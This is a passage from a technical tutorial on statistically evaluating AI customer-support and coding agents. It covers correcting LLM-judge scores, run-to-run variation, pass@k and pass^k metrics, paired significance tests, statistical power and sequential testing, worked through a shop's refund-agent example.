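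The κ between the two managers is a baseline for the judge's κ. Yagubyan cites a survey of human ratings of generated text that found values of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks. If the managers reach only 0.5 on question 4, the question probably needs rewriting, and a low κ for the judge doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is scoring badly.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may not know exactly what they want until they see the outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a prompt that extracted the names of people and organizations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output containing anything other than proper nouns, but later decided that it was enough if most of the entries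 were. One gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. A manager at the shop might accept "within a few days" from version A and then reject it after seeing version B give exact dates.

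Later work uses this kind of change to improve rubrics. The system in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria as it compares outputs, often about evidence, practicality and attempts to game the rubric. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), one model tries to predict experts' comments from a rubric, and another revises the rubric where the predictions fail, for instance because a criterion is missing or too broad. But scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable, so the managers should revise theirs using the tuning transcripts, regrade any that the changes affect, and finalize the rubric before labeling the test transcripts.

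### Correcting the score

Once the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true share of good replies from the share that the judge passes. Call the true share θ, the observed share p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. In these terms, the earlier formula for a score distorted by grading errors is:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp

Solving for θ gives:

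θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose the judge passes 76% of version A's replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The true share of good replies is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 80%. The judge wrongly failed 8% of all replies and wrongly passed 4%, so the raw score was 4 points too low. With these error rates, raw scores are too low when the true share is above two thirds and too high when it is below. The correction applies only to the judge's verdicts, not to the full suite score, which also depends on the code graders.

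Suppose that version B's replies are no better than A's, but are longer, more confident and neatly formatted. The judge still passes 90% of the good replies, but the polish leads it to pass more of the bad ones, and its specificity drops to 0.60. It then passes 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80% of B's replies. B scores 4 points higher than A, although 80% of each version's replies are good.

Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 85.7%, which increases the false gain from 4 points to 5.7. Using B's own specificity gives the correct score, (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 80%.

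Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger version of this error in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions, but two judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, largely because they were poor at spotting its wrong answers. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

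### Combining human labels with judge scores

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, and the corrected score should reflect that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as:

Var(θ) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example for version A, suppose the judge scores n = 200 replies, and the managers have labeled a separate set of m₀ = 40 bad and m₁ = 160 good ones. The corrected 80% then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If the judge were little better than chance, Se + Sp − 1 would be close to zero and the margin would be very large.

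The managers' 200 labels would give a more precise estimate on their own. If the labelled transcripts were a random sample of A's work, the labels would estimate the true share of good replies to within 5.5 points. The corrected judge scores would still have a margin of about 6.4 points, even with an unlimited number of scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone were more precise than corrected scores from any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough as a judge for its corrected scores to be more precise than the human labels alone.

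*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels and the judge together. In the version that Fiedler tests, PPI++, the estimate is:

θ = H + λ(J_all − J_labeled)

H is the share of replies in the labeled sample that people judged good. J_labeled is the judge's pass rate on that sample, and J_all is its pass rate on a much larger set. Suppose the managers pass 78% of a random sample of B's replies. The judge passes 76% of the same sample but 80% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 78 + 0.5 × (80 − 76) = 80%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so if the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. With the judge's error rates for version A and a very large number of judge scores, 200 labels would give a margin of about 4.2 points instead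 of 5.5.

The two methods depend on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of good replies differs between the labeled sample and the full set, while the older formula doesn't. The older formula needs the judge's error rates to stay the same, but Fiedler shows that they can differ between models. Labeling a separate random sample of replies from each version protects against both problems but requires twice as many labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a judge is this inaccurate, whichever formula is used.

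To include the uncertainty in the comparison of A and B, Fiedler resamples the labeled and judged items many times and recalculates the difference each time, keeping each test item's two results together. The spread of the differences gives the interval. A later section covers the standard error of a difference between versions in general.

### Changing the judge

Suppose the shop switches to a better judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 for both versions. If 80% of each version's replies should pass, the new judge passes 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78% of all replies. Comparing B's 78% from the new judge with A's 76% from the old one would show a 2-point gain, even though neither version is better. The team has to score both versions with the new judge, but it can use the saved transcripts instead of running the agents again.

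When the team changes the judge's model or prompt, the managers' labels remain valid because they describe the replies. The team runs the new judge on the labeled transcripts to measure its sensitivity and specificity on versions A and B. Since hosted models can change without notice, the team should also rerun its current judge on these transcripts from time to time. If many verdicts change, the old scores for A and B are out of date.

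## Repeated trials and run-to-run variation

Version A scored 75% in a single *run* of the suite, with one trial per task, and another run could give a different score. The team needs to know how much the score varies between runs before it can attribute a gain to a new prompt.

### Why identical versions give different results

The software running a model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, and a lower temperature makes it favor likely tokens more strongly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works out the probabilities for a simplified support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. With the model's scores unchanged, the agent looks up the order 45% of the time at temperature 2, 64% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

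In practice, that doesn't make the output identical every time. Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the order of addition affects the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) connects this effect with the parallel calculations that graphics chips perform. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that parallel calculation isn't enough to explain the variation, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same answer. The lab found that the main cause is batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the order of addition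 changes with the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference in the result can reverse their ranking.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

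Teams that host their own models can use such software, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. Repeatable output helps with debugging, but it doesn't make the agent reliable. The team gets the same result each time it repeats a task, but a customer who writes "broken" instead of "cracked" might still get a different one.

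The simulated customer, the LLM judge and shared faults such as a slow database also add randomness. A team can isolate the judge's contribution by grading the same saved transcripts several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this for two agents, using three gradings and three complete reruns. For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 1.21 points across the reruns and 0.95 across the gradings. For Kimi 2.6, the figures were 0.70 and 0.79. Three repeats are too few to measure the judge's share precisely, but it was clearly a large part of the variation.

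Scores can vary widely between runs of the same configuration. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration 23 times on a 95-task benchmark with an LLM judge, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If chance had affected each task independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 4.7 points. Something may therefore have shifted many tasks together in some runs, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

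### How a small difference spreads through a long task

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two trials in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was the same in both trials for 93 tokens. Then it continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one trial and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first trial, the model searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

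Repeated trials usually diverge early. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Many of these differences are harmless changes of wording, however, so this measure does not show when the outcomes diverge.

Long office tasks give an agent many chances to take a different route, so its score can vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks across 23 business applications, and most of the tasks took over 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, an employee grievance, three times from the same starting state and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% every time. Shi and colleagues attribute the variation to decisions such as which application to open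 first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful form may not have enough steps left to recover.

They chose those tasks as illustrations, so the swings aren't typical. Across four models, the best of three attempts averaged about 8 percentage points more than a single attempt, including partial credit. No model completed more than 3.8% of the tasks in full.

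### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

For a given task, *pass@1* is the probability that a single trial succeeds, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the task's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, then:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The team doesn't know p, so it runs m trials, counts c successes and uses these estimates, for any k up to m:

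pass@1 ≈ c / m

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success, or only successes.

Suppose version A passes refund-017 in 7 of 10 trials. Those ten trials contain 120 groups of three. All three trials succeeded in 35 groups and all three failed in one, so pass^3 is about 29% and pass@3 about 99%. Cubing the observed 70% pass rate gives a pass^3 estimate of 34%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this method's estimates are too high on average, because it in effect lets one successful trial count more than once.

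An agent that passes ten out of ten trials has an estimated pass^3 of 100%, but its true success rate may be lower. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row.

To get a figure for the whole suite, the team calculates each measure task by task and then averages. The order matters. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has a 42% chance of passing three trials out of three. That holds for a suite if the agent has the same 75% rate on every task. Version A's average of 75% could also arise in other ways:

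| Version A's success rates on the 200 tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% | 6 tasks |
| 100% on half, 50% on half | 75% | 94% | 56% | 5 tasks |
| 100% on 150 tasks, 0% on 50 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 tasks |

Cubing the suite average therefore gives the lowest value that pass^3 could have. The repairs also differ. In the bottom row, there are 50 tasks A can't do at all, so somebody should look for a missing tool or a broken grader. In the top row, A can do every task, but not reliably.

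A model's overall score can stay nearly constant across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on a coding benchmark. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

### Which measure suits which product

pass@k suits a product that can try several times, recognize a success and throw away the failures cheaply. A coding tool with good tests can work like this. A refund agent can't, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person.

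For the shop, pass@1 estimates the share of requests the agent handles correctly. The pass^k metric shows whether customers with the same problem can expect the same treatment, and Anthropic recommends it for agents that deal with customers. pass^k is also the stricter test for a regression suite, where every task should pass every time.

Whether a new version looks better can depend on the choice of measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training, on 507 tasks from five areas of business. The training raised pass@1 in every area, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points, but made no clear difference overall to pass@5 or pass@20. The model probably became more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, an improvement that a customer would notice but pass@20 doesn't measure.

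### 60,000 trials on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds, their own minimal scaffold and R2E-Gym. They ran each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trials.

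The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 percentage points for the most consistent configuration and 6.0 for the least consistent. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A gain of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each version may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. However, DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal scaffold fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, so a team that tests at 0 and deploys at 1 is testing a different version from the one its customers use.

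In R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five trials) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. So in five trials, about 37% of the tasks would produce both successes and failures. If every task had the same 34.4% success rate, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 below 1%, so the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty for this agent. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent in the minimal scaffold, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

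Bjarnason and colleagues also estimated how many runs of each version a team needs to detect a real gain:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

Here n is the number of runs per version, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the gain. The constants allow a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there isn't one, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. For a one-point gain, the formula gives 36 runs per version at the median σ of 1.5 points and 8 at the lowest σ of 0.7. A two-point gain needs 9 at the median σ. Detecting a one-point gain between two versions at the median σ therefore takes 72 runs, or 36,000 trials on this benchmark.

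The formula assumes that runs are independent, that their scores follow a normal distribution, and that both versions have the same known σ. The scores from 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for normality, but with only ten runs such a test can easily miss departures from normality. The result applies only to the tasks in the suite. If version A's runs vary by 5 or 6 tasks out of 200, as in the upper rows of the table, the shop would need four to six runs of each version to detect a 5-point gain on those tasks.

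### Stronger models

The three models in this experiment were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and Devstral-2. All are open-weight models well behind the best of 2026. Stronger models should vary less between runs on the same tasks, because an agent that always succeeds gets the same score every time. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports this pattern for agents that diagnose the causes of system failures. With a weaker model, Luna, three runs of one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With a stronger model, Sol, the same agent scored between 86.7% and 87.8%. Switching from Luna to Sol cut the share of cases that an agent solved in some runs but not all from about a third to 7% or 8%, while the share that it solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points.

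Strong models still vary a lot from run to run on harder tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs each of Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. Depending on the model, 27% to 42% of tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four. The runs came from a public leaderboard, where the models didn't all use the same scaffold and settings, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

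Even the amount of instability is hard to measure with five runs. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. When they repeated the five runs on 50 of those tasks, the share was 46%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability includes consistency between runs, but also how well an agent copes with changed conditions, how predictably it fails and how much harm its failures do, so their result doesn't contradict the improvement from Luna to Sol. Because variation depends so much on the tasks and the agent, the shop has to estimate the standard deviation by running version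 A several times on its own suite, rather than using a figure from a coding benchmark.

### What more trials of the same tasks can't fix

Repeated trials show how an agent does on the tasks in the suite, but they don't substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with widely different success rates and 20 trials of each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave an average success rate of 48% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error, for an estimate of success on all tasks of that kind, was 7.3 points, because the simulation had sampled only 20 tasks. With 100 trials of each task, the incorrect standard error shrank, but the correct one stayed almost the same.

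pass^k is especially fragile in a small suite. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro three trials at each of 119 positions in Chinese chess, and it had a pass@1 of 22.1% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. In random selections of ten positions, pass@1 mostly fell anywhere between 3% and 43%, and pass^3 was zero in half of the selections. A team with only ten tasks could easily have concluded that the agent was never consistent.

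More trials don't correct an unrepresentative suite either. Suppose version A handles 90% of requests about damaged goods correctly and 60% of requests about late returns, and the shop's suite contains 100 tasks of each kind. A's average on the suite is 75%. If 80% of real requests concern damaged goods and 20% concern late returns, A handles 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them correctly. A hundred trials per task would still give 75%, so the shop has to weight the two kinds of task by how often customers ask about them. Weighting can't account for kinds of request that the suite leaves out, so the shop has to write new tasks for those.

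## Deciding whether one version is better than another

The shop repairs the faulty tasks and graders it found, then runs both versions again with one trial per task. Version A now passes 160 of the 200 tasks (80%) and version B passes 168 (84%). B passes 20 tasks that A failed and fails 12 that A passed, a net gain of 8 tasks, or 4 percentage points. Two equally good versions would rarely tie, so the shop needs to know how large a lead chance alone could produce.

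### The standard error of a difference

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller of Anthropic (2024), set out the method that much of the later work builds on. It treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The sample score estimates the score on the larger set, and the *standard error* is the typical distance between the two due to chance. For pass/fail results it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Version A's standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or 2.8 points, and B's is 2.6 points.

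A and B ran on the same tasks, so a suite that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both scores, and that part of the error cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than the √(2.8² + 2.6²) = 3.8 points it would be if A and B had run on different tasks and their errors were independent.

Miller therefore does the subtraction task by task. The *paired difference* d is +1 if only B passes the task, −1 if only A passes, and 0 if they agree:

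average of d = (20 − 12)/200 = 0.04

variance of d = 32/200 − 0.04² = 0.1584

standard error = √(0.1584/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gain, which here gives −1.5 to +9.5 points. If the team repeated the comparison many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. This one contains zero, so B could be slightly worse than A, the same, or a lot better. Without pairing, the interval would be wider, from −3.5 to +11.5.

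For a paired comparison, the team must save both versions' results on every task, because two average scores don't show where the versions disagreed. Both versions must also receive the same task, not just tasks with the same label. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned comparison in which one system was due to receive a modified copy of the code repository and the other the original, under the same task label.

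### Counting the disagreements

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 32 tasks on which the versions disagree. If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either, like a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability that 32 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 12, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(32, 20) + C(32, 21) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² ≈ 0.22

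So more than one in five comparisons between equally good versions would produce a split this uneven. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05. With 32 disagreements, that requires a split of at least 23 to 9. A split of 22 to 10 narrowly misses the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0501. The shop's original 5-point lead, with 22 gains and 12 losses, had a p-value of 0.12.

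A common shortcut replaces the sum with an approximate formula. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluation results, uses the exact sum for fewer than 25 disagreements and the approximation for 25 or more. For the shop's 32 disagreements, both methods give 0.22.

### Suites too small for the usual formulas

The confidence interval above relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many suites are too small for this. They simulated tests of models with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 tasks, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable for smaller suites and for comparisons of two models. The bootstrap,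 which resamples the observed results thousands of times to estimate their spread, was also unreliable.

The standard formula doesn't work for a perfect score. Suppose 30 of the shop's tasks involve customers who can't prove who they are, and version A passes all 30. The formula gives √(1 × 0/30) = 0, as if A could never fail. The Wilson interval, a different formula for pass rates, gives a range of 89% to 100%. The two methods nearly agree for A's score of 160 out of 200, where the standard formula gives 74.5% to 85.5% and Wilson's gives 73.9% to 85.0%.

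Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of possible success rates and use the results to update how likely each one is. A team can then state the probability that B is better than A. A simple version for the shop uses only the 32 disagreements and starts by treating every possible share of wins for B as equally likely. After 20 wins and 12 losses, the probability that B is better is about 92%.

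That figure sounds much more favorable than a p-value of 0.22, but any advantage, however tiny, counts as better. The figure also depends on the starting assumption. If most of the shop's earlier prompt rewrites made no difference, the team should give small effects more weight at the start, which would usually make the result less decisive.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formulas work well on large suites but deliberately name no cutoff. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for small suites. However, Arawjo reports that one Bayesian paired method designed for small samples performs worse beyond about 125 tasks. For the shop's 200 pass/fail results, the exact McNemar test avoids the bell-curve assumption. The test still assumes the verdicts are correct, and Arawjo found that tests run on uncorrected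 LLM judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people.

### Task variance and trial variance

Miller separates the variance due to the choice of tasks from the variance between trials of the same task. Write x for a version's success rate on a task and σ² for the variance between its trials of that task. With K trials of each of n tasks, the squared standard error of a version's score is:

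[Var(x) + (average σ²)/K] / n

Running more trials per task shrinks only the σ² term, while adding tasks shrinks both the σ² and Var(x) terms. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Running two trials per task instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and running four cuts it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

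When Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, a lead of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 fell to 0.0035 after three new runs of each.

How much scores vary between questions, and between repeated trials of the same question, depends on the task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83% each. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less from question to question. Extra trials would therefore help more with the logic questions.

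NIST also distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of tasks, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all similar tasks. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it includes the luck of which tasks are in the suite. Suppose the shop's repeated trials put σ² at 0.05 for each version. Of the paired variance of 0.1584, trials then account for 0.10, which leaves 0.0584 for real differences between tasks. If the team runs three trials per task and B still leads by 4 points, the 95% intervals are:

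- On these 200 tasks: 4 ± 1.96 × √((0.10/3)/200), or +1.5 to +6.5 points.
- On all similar tasks: 4 ± 1.96 × √((0.0584 + 0.10/3)/200), or −0.2 to +8.2 points.

B would then be better on this suite, but the team couldn't be confident that it was better at refunds in general. Among the 22 models NIST studied, some pairs likewise differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

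NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which jointly estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability. These models often give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions. A companion document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is a draft guide to running such tests on models and agents. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026.

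Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove trial variance unless customers will also get the lower temperature. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it passes the same half of the questions every time and fails the rest. Trial variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged, and the team can no longer reduce it with repeated trials. If the chances were instead spread evenly from one third to 100%, lowering the temperature would also raise the average score from 67% to 75%.

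### Related tasks count for less

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the shop's 200 tasks are 50 scenarios in four variants each, such as the same cracked kettle with four different delivery dates. If B handles one variant, it can probably handle the others, so the four results contain less information than results from four unrelated tasks would.

A *clustered standard error* corrects for this. The team adds up the deviations from the average within each scenario before squaring them:

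standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over scenarios of [ Σ within the scenario of (d − average d) ]² )

In the extreme case, the four variants of a scenario always change together, so B's 20 gains come from 5 scenarios and its 12 losses from 3. The standard error doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 points, and the interval becomes −7 to +15 points. McNemar's test on 5 scenarios against 3 gives a p-value of 0.73. If the variants change independently, the correction makes almost no difference.

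Miller measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow on small suites, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the clusters for those suites.

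### How many tasks the comparison needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. The team has to choose that size before the run. Jarmak recommends the smallest difference that would change the decision, and warns against using the observed difference, since a small observed gain would then always make the test appear to have low power. Suppose the shop had already decided that a 4-point gain would justify switching to B.

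Miller's formula for the number of tasks, with V for the variance of the paired differences and δ for the gain to detect, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The constants again stand for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With the shop's V of 0.1584 and a δ of 0.04, n is about 776 tasks. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,443.

With 200 tasks, the power to detect a real 4-point gain is only about 30%. Any statistically significant gain would also overstate the real one, because with a standard error of 2.8 points, a measured gain must be at least 5.5 points to be significant.

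More trials can replace some of the tasks. The table shows the smallest gain that the shop could detect with 80% power, assuming that the variances stay the same:

| Tasks | One trial per task | Three trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 11.1 points | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 7.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 5.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 800 | 3.9 points | 3.0 points |

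To detect a 4-point gain, the shop would need 776 tasks if it ran each task once, or about 450 if it ran each three times. The second option uses fewer tasks but takes 1,350 trials of each version instead of 776, so it makes sense if writing and checking tasks costs more than running them. Even with unlimited trials per task, the shop would need at least 286 tasks.

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example with a 3-point difference.

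### Better, worse or undecided

A team that must call every result a win or a loss will often be guessing, so a better rule allows three verdicts. B is better if the whole interval is above zero, worse if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise the result is undecided. The shop's result, with an interval of −1.5 to +9.5, is undecided. That doesn't mean the versions are equal, because the interval also allows a gain of 9 points.

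Sometimes B only has to be good enough. It might cost half as much to run, and the shop might accept a small loss of quality in return. The team then sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss it will accept, and checks whether the interval rules out anything worse. With a margin of 3 points, possible results include:

| 95% interval for B minus A | Is B better? | Is any loss within 3 points? |
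|---|---|---|
| +1 to +9 | better | yes |
| −1.5 to +9.5 | undecided | yes |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | worse | yes |
| −6 to +4 | undecided | undecided |
| −9 to −4 | worse | no |

The shop's result is in the second row. The data don't show that B is better, but they rule out an average loss of more than 3 points. With a margin of 1 point, both answers would be undecided.

The team should choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that B meets. A narrow margin can require more tasks than testing for improvement does. If the versions are really equal but disagree on 16% of tasks, the team needs about 1,394 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. If B is really 4 points better, about 253 are enough.

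### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

If B is far better or far worse than A, the team may not need all 776 tasks to find out. But it can't check the p-value after every batch and stop when it drops below 0.05, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that early stopping is routine when every model call costs money.

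Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every trial. Suppose an agent should pass 90% of trials, and the team wants to detect a fall to 80%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. The test keeps a running total:

- Each pass adds log(0.80/0.90) = −0.12.
- Each failure adds log(0.20/0.10) = +0.69.
- At −2.25, which is log(0.10/0.95), the team stops and passes the agent.
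- At +2.89, which is log(0.90/0.05), the team stops and fails it.

A run of twenty passes or five failures is enough to end the test. Wald's formulas give an average length of about 54 trials, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 100.

A newer method works like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and bets a quarter of the current stake on B before each disagreement. The stake grows by 25% if B wins and shrinks by 25% if A wins. If the versions are equally good, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop at any time, but can declare B better only if the stake has reached 20. After 20 wins and 12 losses, the stake is 1.25²⁰ × 0.75¹² ≈ 2.7. If wins and losses continued in that ratio, it would reach 20 after about 95 disagreements, or roughly 590 tasks. *Sample Efficient Ranking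 of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this kind of test to rank models.

### AgentAssay and the 78% saving

*AgentAssay* combines three verdicts, an acceptable loss and Wald's test in a software package for agents. It runs one scenario many times and calculates a Wilson interval for the pass rate. If the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials, the verdict is "inconclusive" after 50 or 100 trials and "pass" after 200. A suite fails if any scenario fails, with Holm's correction (explained below) for the number of scenarios.

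AgentAssay reports a regression if the drop from the old version to the new one is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. It reports a pass if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough power. This is looser than a non-inferiority margin. With just enough trials to detect a 10-point drop, a measured drop of 5 points would pass, although its 95% interval extends to almost 12 points.

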